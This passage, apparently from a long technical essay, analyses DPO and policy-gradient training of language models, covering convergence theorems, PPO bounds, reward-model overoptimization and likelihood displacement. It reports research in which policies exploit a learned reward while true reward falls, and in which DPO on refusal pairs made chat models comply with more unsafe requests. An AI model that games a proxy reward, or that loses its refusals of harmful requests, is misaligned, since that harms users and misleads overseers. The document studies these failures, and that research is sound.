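Kim and colleagues study how the source of the pairs affects each update. According to their first theorem, a small step makes a response more probable if its true average chance of beating the responses it is paired with in the data is higher than the current policy implies, and less probable if it is lower. The change is proportional to this gap and to how often the response appears in the data, so a response that never appears keeps the same probability.

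This is correct for logits in the tabular case, where it matches the formula for d_i, but not for probabilities. The proof treats each response separately and leaves out the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. In the skewed example, A wins more often than the policy implies, so the theorem predicts that A becomes more probable. Instead, A's probability falls from 0.900 to 0.854 because B's logit rises much faster than A's.

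The omission can be harmless when each response has a tiny probability, as most long texts do. Kim and colleagues tested single gradient steps on pairs for 64 prompts. A step on one pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and left the probability of an unrelated response nearly unchanged. It also made a paraphrase of the preferred response more likely, though a tabular policy would treat the paraphrase as a separate entry. When they took one step on all the pairs together, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to interference between responses with similar meanings.

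They also examine data with better responses, using a simplified model in which the policy is a linear prediction plus random noise, and reward is higher the closer the output is to the correct value. One response in each pair is the best of K samples, and the other is an ordinary sample. When the policy is far from the correct answer, choosing the best of K makes the two responses differ more, which strengthens the gradient. In simulations, the policy moved towards the correct parameters faster with the best of eight samples than with the best of two or a single sample.

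The effect was smaller in a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Kim and colleagues replaced the preferred responses in a public dataset with the model's best samples, as chosen by a reward model. The model trained on the new data beat the one trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, which started from the improved model and used its samples, the figure was 58.6%. The new responses were better as well as more typical of the model, and the second round added training, so the results don't isolate the effect of matching the data to the policy.

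### Is the loss averaged over the wrong distribution?

In the blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho attributes DPO's bias towards long responses to the same mismatch. His students had told him that DPO often produces models with an unreasonable preference for such responses, even when the preferred and rejected responses in the data don't differ in length. He argues that the loss is an average over pairs from the reference model, while what matters is the responses the trained model will produce. Lowering this loss doesn't ensure that a good response from the data becomes much more likely than some arbitrary text outside the data.

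In the ideal setting, the objection doesn't affect the endpoint, because the target policy minimises the loss under any weights that link all the responses. It does apply to the path training takes, because DPO's weights don't depend on the current policy's probabilities as reward does, a difference the covariance formula makes precise. It also applies when the data leave out some responses, as real data always do.

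Cho proposes what he calls a proper loss, which averages the DPO loss over pairs from the current model. Changing the model then affects the loss through both the margins and the pairs the model produces. The gradient therefore gains a second term, which involves the likelihood of both the preferred and the rejected response. Cho considers this term extremely important because it makes the trained model more likely to produce responses on which it has a low loss.

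A low loss on a pair means that the model predicts the judges well, not that the responses are good. The post prints the DPO loss with its sign reversed. With the sign corrected, the second term of the gradient moves the policy away from the target in the three-response example. At the target every margin is right, so the ordinary DPO term of the gradient is zero. The average loss is 0.689 on pairs that include A, 0.586 on those that include B, and 0.373 on those that include C. It is highest for A because two samples from this policy are usually both A, and the judges' choice between identical responses is random. Minimising the proposed loss would therefore shift probability from A to B and C.

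Sampling pairs from the current policy without adding the second term avoids this problem. The DPO push is then weighted by π(i)π(j), as in the policy gradient, and the two differ only by the logistic function. Shi and colleagues prove that a more elaborate sampling scheme aligns DPO's gradient with that of J, apart from an error that depends on the square of the remaining errors in the reward gaps.

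Cho also considers keeping the old pairs and weighting each in proportion to π(y | x)π(y′ | x)/(π_ref(y | x)π_ref(y′ | x)), the current probability of drawing it divided by the original probability. He warns that the variance of this estimate grows quickly as the model changes. If training has made both responses in a pair 20 times as likely, that pair counts 400 times as much as before, and a few such pairs can dominate the gradient. Fresh pairs avoid this problem but need new judgements, which are often costly. The post includes no experiments.

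### Two ways of approaching the target

Raising J, as reinforcement learning does, is the same as lowering KL(π‖π*), by the yardstick identity. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO instead lowers KL(π*‖π), with the arguments swapped. Both divergences are zero only at π*, but elsewhere one can fall while the other rises.

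Their proof concerns a generalised version of DPO. For each prompt it draws K responses from the reference policy instead of two, and it replaces the single label with graded weights from a reward model. As K grows without limit, the gradient of this loss approaches the gradient of KL(π*‖π). Stating the result this simply also requires β to divide the rewards, whereas in ordinary DPO β multiplies the log-probability ratios. The two versions coincide when β = 1.

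For a tabular policy, gradient descent on KL(π*‖π) changes each logit in proportion to π*(i) − π(i). In the three-response example, this direction is close to those of the policy gradient and ordinary DPO at the start. For every unit that A's logit rises, B's falls by 0.86 and C's by 0.14. The corresponding falls are 0.81 and 0.19 under the policy gradient, and 0.84 and 0.16 under ordinary DPO with pairs from the reference policy.

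They can also differ in whether reward rises. Take responses with rewards 5, 0 and −10, reference probabilities of 5%, 85% and 10%, and β = 1. The target policy produces the first response about 90% of the time, the second 10% and the third almost never. A step that lowers KL(π*‖π) sharply lowers the second response's logit, since its probability has to fall from 85% to 10%. The third response's probability has to fall by only 10 points, so its logit falls much less. The third response therefore gains probability initially, and expected reward falls. Ordinary DPO with pairs from the same reference policy raises reward at its first step here, because the third response loses nearly all its comparisons.

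The many-response limit isn't a reliable guide to how training on pairs behaves. The limit also depends on where the responses come from. With the skewed data, KL(π*‖π) rises from 0.029 to 0.065 during the first phase. The theorem does establish that a DPO-style loss can differ from reinforcement learning in its direction, even with many responses drawn from the reference policy.

Ji and colleagues propose efficient exact optimisation (EXO), which uses the same samples but reverses the direction of the divergence. In the limit of many samples, its gradient points in the direction that raises J, for any network. They tested it by training GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews, where the known reward was a classifier's score of how positive the completions were. EXO's checkpoints had higher reward than DPO's at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter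 model with each method on preference pairs for summarisation. GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the starting model's 83% of the time, compared with 57% for DPO's.

These results favour EXO, but the pairwise comparison is only indirect evidence about the direction of the divergence, because EXO's guarantee needs many responses per prompt. The pairwise version of EXO also smooths the labels, which gives each margin a finite optimum, whereas DPO's one-way labels give no finite optimum. The film-review experiment with a learned reward model is a more direct test, where both methods used several responses per prompt and graded scores. Going from four responses to eight worsened the trade-off between reward and KL divergence for the generalised DPO, while EXO's results began to converge.

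## What does policy gradient guarantee, and under what conditions?

A short enough gradient step improves the objective it is taken on, whether that is the DPO loss or J, and the same inequality proves both cases. The advantage of policy gradient methods is that J defines the target policy π*, so by the yardstick identity each step that raises J also reduces the policy's divergence from π*. But the guarantee requires exact gradients, and it covers only the reward used in training.

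### The gradient of J

Let f(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) be the penalised reward of a response, so that J is the average of f over the policy's own responses. Changing the parameters θ affects this average through the probabilities and through f itself. The derivative of f is −β∇log π_θ(y | x), which averages to zero under the policy, so only the change in probabilities matters:

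∇J = E((f(x, y) − b(x)) ∇log π_θ(y | x)), with y drawn from π_θ.

Here b(x) is a baseline, which can be any number that doesn't depend on the response. Subtracting it doesn't change the gradient, again because the derivatives of the log-probabilities average to zero. For a tabular policy, the derivative of J with respect to the logit s_i is

g_i = π(i)(f_i − f̄),

where f̄ is the average of f under the policy. This is the sum over pairs given earlier, in a shorter form.

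### Why a short step raises J

Suppose J is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. Then a step d satisfies

J(θ + d) ≥ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·d − (L/2)‖d‖².

The last term allows for the gradient changing along the way. Setting d = η∇J(θ), where η is the step size, gives

J(θ + η∇J) ≥ J(θ) + η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J‖².

If η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least one half, so J rises by at least (η/2)‖∇J‖². This ascent inequality holds for a network as well as for a table of probabilities, as long as J is smooth in the network's parameters.

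The objective therefore strictly increases until the gradient is zero. For a tabular policy that gives every response nonzero probability, the gradient is zero only when f is the same for every response, which is true only of the target policy. A neural network can have other points where the gradient is zero.

In the three-response example with β = 1, we take one policy gradient step of size η = 1 from the reference policy. At the reference policy, the average reward is 1.89 and the penalty is zero, so f equals r.

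| Response | Reward | Probability before | Gradient for its logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.915 |
| B | 1 | 0.090 | −0.080 | 0.076 |
| C | 0 | 0.010 | −0.019 | 0.009 |

Expected reward rises from 1.890 to 1.905 and J from 1.890 to 1.904. The squared length of the gradient is 0.0166, so the inequality requires J to rise by at least 0.0083. It rises by 0.0142.

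The step size in the table is larger than those for which theory guarantees improvement in advance. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bounds the smoothness of expected reward and of entropy for tabular policies. Combining these bounds gives an L of at most about 29 here, which guarantees improvement only for step sizes up to about 0.034.

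But longer steps can lower J. In the earlier example with two responses, where the reference policy produces the better one 20% of the time and β = 1, a step of size 1 raises J from 0.20 to 0.25. A step of size 20 in the same direction raises the probability of the better response to 99% but lowers J to −0.57.

### Why reward can't end up below its starting level

The ascent inequality concerns J, and raw reward can fall from one step to the next if the KL penalty falls by more. But raw reward can't fall below its starting level, because any policy that earns less than the reference policy also has a lower J, as noted earlier. More precisely, any policy π with J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) satisfies

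E_π(r) ≥ E_ref(r) + β KL(π‖π_ref).

This result holds for every policy that exact gradient ascent passes through from π_ref, provided the steps are short enough. It also holds for an exact maximiser of J among the policies the network can represent, even if they don't include π*. They do include π_ref, since training starts there, so the maximiser's J is at least as high as π_ref's. With several prompts, the result applies to the average reward across them, and reward on some prompts may fall.

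For the target policy, the yardstick identity gives the gain exactly:

E_π*(r) − E_ref(r) = β(KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)).

In the three-response example, reward rises from 1.890 to 1.962. This increase of 0.072 equals the sum of the two divergences, 0.029 and 0.042, apart from rounding.

### How quickly does exact ascent reach the best policy?

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that, without a KL penalty, exact gradient ascent on a tabular policy's logits converges to the best policy in the limit, and expected reward never falls along the way. The theorem requires a small step size and a starting distribution that gives every state some probability. Steady improvement alone doesn't imply convergence to the best policy, because expected reward isn't a concave function of the logits. The best policy always produces the highest-reward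 response, which requires infinitely large differences between logits.

Mei and colleagues added a convergence rate. For a single prompt with rewards between 0 and 1, expected reward is at most 1/(c²t) below the optimum after t steps, where c is the lowest probability the best response has during training. Convergence can be very slow. In one of their examples, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. Starting from 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moves towards the response with reward 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. For part of that time, the best response loses probability even though expected reward rises at every step. A fall in the best response's probability therefore doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong.

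With the KL penalty, the shortfall from J(π*) for a single prompt shrinks at least exponentially with the number of steps. This follows, after rescaling the rewards, from a result by Mei and colleagues, who also studied an objective that rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. J has the same form, because adding β log π_ref(y | x) to each response's reward turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with coefficient β.

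However, the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. For a language model, that probability is so close to zero that the guaranteed rate has no practical meaning.

### Bounds for longer steps

The ascent inequality requires knowing L, and the resulting steps may be tiny. Older work studies how far a policy can move in one update and still be guaranteed to improve. It treats a response as a sequence of decisions, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. An action's advantage is how much more reward it leads to, on average, than an action sampled from the policy in that state.

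Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration. It finds a second policy π′ whose actions have a positive average advantage in the states that the current policy visits. It then moves only part of the way, to the mixture (1 − α)π + απ′. They proved that expected reward rises by at least

(α/(1 − γ)) × (A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))).

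A is the average advantage of π′, ε is the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′ in any single state, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. The subtracted term accounts for early choices that lead to different later states, where π′ may do badly. For small α that term is small, so a positive A guarantees improvement.

When the policy chooses a whole response in a single action, as in the tabular examples, γ = 0 and the subtracted term vanishes. Moving any fraction of the way to a policy with higher expected reward then always raises expected reward. Such a move may not help when the policy builds a response token by token.

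A mixture of two networks is awkward to use, because it means keeping both. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any new policy. Let S(π) be the reward that the new policy would earn if its choices didn't change which states it visits. Then its actual reward is at least

S(π) − C × (the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²,

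where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action. At the old policy this lower bound equals actual reward. If an update maximises the bound, its value can't fall below that starting point, and actual reward is at least as high as the bound. Repeating the update therefore produces policies whose reward never falls.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600, so a predicted gain of 0.01 guarantees improvement only if the largest divergence stays below about 0.00000025. Schulman and colleagues noted that using this C would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the divergence to a chosen amount, averages it over states rather than taking the largest, and estimates everything from samples. In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, they found that it still "tends to give monotonic improvement". *Constrained Policy Optimization*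 (2017) later proved a limit on how much performance can fall in one update of this kind, but did not prove that performance rises.

The bounds are even weaker for language models. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the classical penalty grows with the square of the sequence length, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 tokens multiplies it by 10,000. At that length the bounds no longer guarantee any improvement. The paper derives tighter bounds and proposes excluding a response from the update if the policies differ too much at any token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the bounds for finite-length responses without discounting, where the original C would be infinite. One version uses the average divergence instead of the largest and is tighter for long responses.

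### What is known about PPO

PPO replaces the limit on KL divergence with clipping. For each token in a batch of sampled responses, let ρ be the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO takes several gradient steps on the batch to raise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the token's estimated advantage and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces ρ by the nearest value within that range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely. This removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't prevent other tokens' updates from pushing the probability past the limit.

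*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, aims for a simpler algorithm that "emulates the monotonic improvement of TRPO". *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) observes that clipping doesn't formally limit how far the policy moves, but that the clipped objective fits a general theory called mirror learning, which guarantees monotonic improvement. That guarantee holds for an idealised algorithm and doesn't cover PPO in practice, which takes a few noisy gradient steps on each batch using estimated advantages.

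Recent theory treats PPO as approximate gradient ascent instead. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, note that the first step on each new batch follows the policy gradient, while later steps on the same batch follow it less and less accurately. In their model the error is at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved since sampling. With exact calculations and a small enough step size, the smallest squared gradient that training encounters is at most

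2Δ/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6,

where Δ is the initial shortfall from the best attainable reward, C is the number of batches, K is the number of steps per batch, and R and G are constants of the problem. More training shrinks the first term. The second comes from reusing each batch, so it is zero when K = 1 and otherwise falls only if the step size does.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds sampling noise and a learned critic, the network that estimates expected reward from each state. If the settings stay fixed, its bound has a floor that more training doesn't remove. Batch reuse, drift between the sampling policy and the current one, and clipping contribute to the floor. The conditions are strong, including a minimum probability for every relevant action, and the results don't cover unrestricted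 neural networks.

Both analyses bound the size of the gradient over a whole run, but they don't show that reward rises at every step. The gradient can also be small at a poor policy.

### Sampled gradients

Even with a single step per batch, real training estimates ∇J from a limited number of responses. If the estimate is correct on average and has variance σ², the ascent inequality becomes

E(J after the step) ≥ J(θ) + (η/2)‖∇J‖² − (L/2)η²σ².

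When the gradient is estimated from samples, expected reward is guaranteed to rise only on average over possible samples, and only while ‖∇J‖² exceeds Lησ². Larger batches reduce σ² and shorter steps reduce η, so both make this condition easier to meet.

The three-response example shows that steps can be correct on average even though some of them lower expected reward. Suppose each step uses one response sampled from the reference policy, weighted by its reward with no baseline. B is sampled 9% of the time. Because its reward is positive, the step makes B more likely, mostly by taking probability from A, and expected reward falls. With the average reward of 1.89 as the baseline, B's weight becomes −0.89, so sampling B makes it less likely. In this example, a short step then raises expected reward whichever response is sampled.

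PPO's critic provides such a baseline, but its predictions are only estimates. Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off between noise and bias. Advantages computed from complete responses are correct on average but noisy, while using the critic to predict the rest of a response reduces the noise but introduces the critic's errors. If the advantages are biased, even the average step may point in the wrong direction.

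Enough sampling can make improvement at every step very likely. Kakade and Langford gave a version of conservative policy iteration that estimates the advantage of each proposed update and stops when the estimate is too small to trust. Every update it makes improves the policy, with a probability chosen in advance. It needs at most 72R²/ε² rounds of fresh samples, where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the accuracy sought. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 7,200 rounds. PPO does not check whether the estimated advantage is large enough to trust before it updates.

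### When the gradient nearly vanishes

Strict improvement can also be too slow to notice. From the formula for g_i,

‖∇J‖² = the sum over i of π(i)²(f_i − f̄)² ≤ the sum over i of π(i)(f_i − f̄)²,

and the right-hand side is the variance of the penalised reward under the current policy. The gradient of a tabular policy is therefore never longer than the standard deviation of that reward. If nearly all the responses that a model writes earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, however much better some rare response may be. For a network, the same bound holds up to a factor that depends on how sensitive the log-probabilities are to the parameters.

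Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the better one. Without the KL penalty, exact gradient ascent with η = 1 takes about half a million steps to make the better response common. If the gradient is estimated from samples instead, a batch of 1,000 responses has only a 0.1% chance of including the better one.

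Policy gradient does worse on tasks with many successive decisions. Agarwal and colleagues constructed a chain of about 1,000 states with reward only at the far end. If the policy has less than a one-in-four chance of choosing the right action in each state, the gradient's norm is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy is far from optimal. In a similar example by Kakade and Langford with 50 states, a policy that chooses at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, every sampled gradient is zero, which they note is an accurate estimate of the gradient's size but gives no information about its direction.

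DPO doesn't have this weakness. Its fixed weights can make reward fall, but they also let it learn immediately from a rare good response if the dataset contains one.

### Rising learned reward and falling true reward

All of these results concern the reward that training uses, which in the two-stage method is the learned reward r_φ. Writing e = r_φ − r for the reward model's error,

gain in true reward = gain in learned reward − (E_π(e) − E_ref(e)).

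The error term grows if the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Even a policy that exactly maximises the learned J can therefore earn less true reward than the reference policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. People's judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the experimenters used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO on a GPT-3-style policy with 1.2 billion parameters, using the smaller models' scores as the reward and, in most runs, no KL penalty. True reward first rose and later fell while the learned reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial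 policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. By this formula the gain is greatest at d = exp(a/b − 1) and disappears entirely at a divergence about 7.4 times as large.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues showed that simple noise can't explain the decline. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed errors, the true reward would keep rising with it, but more slowly. A KL penalty didn't improve the true reward reached at a given KL divergence. It acted much like stopping training earlier, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

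Those experiments used the models of 2022, and they produced no clear law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, and the initial policy has no information about them. The largest possible gain then grows roughly as

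√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Allowing more divergence is useful only up to about log M. Beyond that, the data can't support further gains. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward achieved, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that model are stronger evidence of very slow growth than of the exact formula √(log M).

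The experiments used either the response with the highest learned reward among many samples, or samples from the initial policy reweighted by the exponential of the learned reward. Neither method trains a policy. Reweighting approximates the target policy for the learned reward, which is the policy that perfect optimisation of J would reach. The same slow growth appeared there, so PPO's steps aren't the cause. The theoretical upper limit applies to any policy that learns about rewards only through the comparisons, including one trained with DPO.

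### What survives of the contrast with DPO

In the three-response example with skewed data, DPO lowers reward even with judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited data, exact gradients and arbitrarily small steps. Under the same conditions, gradient ascent on J raises J at every step until it reaches the target, and no policy along the way earns less reward than the reference policy. None of the qualifications above removes this difference, because it concerns the direction of the exact gradient.

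If J, computed with the learned reward, falls during a policy gradient run, the cause is a step that is too long or an error in the estimated gradient. An engineer can reduce these problems with shorter steps, larger batches, less reuse of each batch and a better critic. Shorter steps and more preference pairs in the same proportions don't remove DPO's initial fall in J, because the average DPO gradient itself points in a direction that lowers J.

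Reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to improve the model at every step. No theorem establishes such a guarantee for PPO as engineers run it on large language models, and even exact ascent on J can lower true reward when the reward model is wrong. Policy gradient doesn't have a better endpoint than DPO either, since both lead to π* in the ideal setting. DPO may reach π* sooner if the policy almost never writes the good responses.

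## Where does the probability go when the preferred response becomes less likely?

For a given pair, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's probability from 30% to 20% and the rejected response's from 10% to 1%. The odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise from 3 to 20, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.140. The total probability of all other responses rises from 60% to 79%, which has no effect on the loss.

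A step on a single pair can't have this effect on a tabular policy, because it moves only the two responses' logits and the preferred response always gains probability. In a network, the two responses share parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to those parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so

- log π(y_w) changes in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, and
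- log π(y_l) changes in proportion to g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

The preferred response becomes less likely exactly when g_w·g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖², where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. This can happen only if g_l is longer than g_w, and the rejected response's log-probability then falls even faster. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that the preferred response becomes more likely when g_w is longer than g_l.

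In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that it also occurs on test data.

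### Training on a single word

Earlier researchers attributed the preferred response's drop in probability to limited model capacity, long responses, interference between training examples, or the supervised training that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a case with almost none of these complications. They gave a model a statement and had it answer with one token whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the lowest probability that the preferred token reached during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

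| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
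| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the preferred response's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because Llama-3-8B shifted probability from "Yes" to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. Harmful shifts occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The results were similar without the supervised round of training, and with IPO instead of DPO.

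### Why similar responses cause it

Before each token, a language model computes a hidden embedding h, a vector that represents the text so far. Each token z has a vector W_z, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product W_z·h. The log-probability gap between the preferred token w and the dispreferred token l is therefore (W_w − W_l)·h. DPO widens this gap by moving h in the direction W_w − W_l, which changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l).

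To see how "Yes" can gain probability, suppose each unembedding is a single number for how strongly the token expresses agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1, towards agreement. If h moves by 2, the logit of "Yes" rises by 2, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" falls by 4. If the probabilities start at 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", they become 13% "No", 86% "Yes" and 0.1% "Never". With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. If "Yes" is the worst answer, expected reward also falls.

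Training also changes the unembeddings, and that part of the update favours the preferred token, as in a table. Razin and colleagues analyse both parts together. For a single pair of tokens, they prove that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger

W_w·W_l + the sum over other tokens z of π(z) W_z·(W_w − W_l).

The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings, and the second is large when the unembeddings of likely alternatives point in the direction W_w − W_l. Subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they have in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

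For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position matter too. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This has the same form as the condition for a falling likelihood, g_w·g_l − ‖g_w‖² > 0, with embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly. It also sets some coefficients to one; Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive. The result describes the change at one moment in training, not over a whole run.

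The CHES score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public datasets by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the log-probability of preferred responses always fell more after training on higher-scoring groups, and it rose after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits between the two responses and the inner product of their last hidden embeddings, had no such relationship.

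### Refusals that became compliance

Razin and colleagues also tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a separate reward model broke ties. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out requests were similar.

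If we treat refusing as the reward, these models ended with less reward than they started with, and so with a lower J. The pairs were on-policy at the start of training, so this failure doesn't require a mismatch between the data and the model. For a tabular policy with small reward gaps, the first DPO step on such pairs would have raised reward.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Pairs of the same type, whether two refusals or two non-refusals, tended to have high CHES scores, and training on either type alone also reduced refusals. To prevent this, Razin and colleagues first divided each sum in the score by the length of its response, because a longer rejected response otherwise tends to raise the score. They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and training on those raised the refusal rate above its starting level.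 Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusals fell again.

This kind of filtering is practical only if a small share of the data is enough. Razin and colleagues did not test whether it helps with general instruction following. They note that DPO often works well there and that displacement may usually be benign.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to training that pushes down a response that was already unlikely. For a single next token, a gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token y_l lowers its logit by η(1 − π(y_l)) and raises the logit of every other token i by ηπ(i). The most likely alternative gets the largest increase, which can be enough to lower the probability of every other token.

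This calculation compares an unlikely rejected token with a likely one, using η = 1.

| Next token | Unlikely rejected token: before | After | Likely rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.324 |
| Most likely alternative | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.300 | 0.433 |
| Second alternative | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.150 | 0.186 |
| Third alternative | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

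When the rejected token starts at 50%, all the alternatives gain probability. When it starts at 1%, it loses less than one percentage point, but the second and third alternatives together lose nearly five points to the most likely token. If the second alternative was the preferred token, its probability has more than halved.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. If both responses were single tokens after the same text, the ηπ(i) terms from the two pushes would cancel, and only the logits of those two tokens would change. Once longer responses diverge, the terms belong to different next-token distributions and no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated for longer responses.

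Ren and Sutherland's measurements fit this account. They ran DPO on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences, all of which eventually fell. They also recorded the model's most likely token at each position along the preferred response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. The model had become more confident in what it already tended to write, whether or not judges liked it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

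They then tried including the rejected responses in the supervised training before DPO. This seems counterintuitive, but it makes those responses more likely at the start, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its responses to the usual model's 69% of the time and Claude 60%. After six passes, the rates were 67% and 54%.

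Squeezing and embedding similarity require different data to fix. On-policy pairs reduce squeezing because the model already gives both responses a reasonable probability. But if a model nearly always refuses, its on-policy pairs will mostly be pairs of refusals, which are very similar.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why the preferred response becomes less likely. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is π(y_w)/π(y_l) times as large as the derivative for the preferred response, and this ratio grows very large as the rejected response becomes rare. But a network doesn't adjust probabilities directly, and the two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, so the ratio alone can't explain the fall. In the paper's small simulated model, the preferred responses gained probability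 at first and lost it later, as the model shifted towards responses absent from the data.

### When a falling likelihood is an improvement

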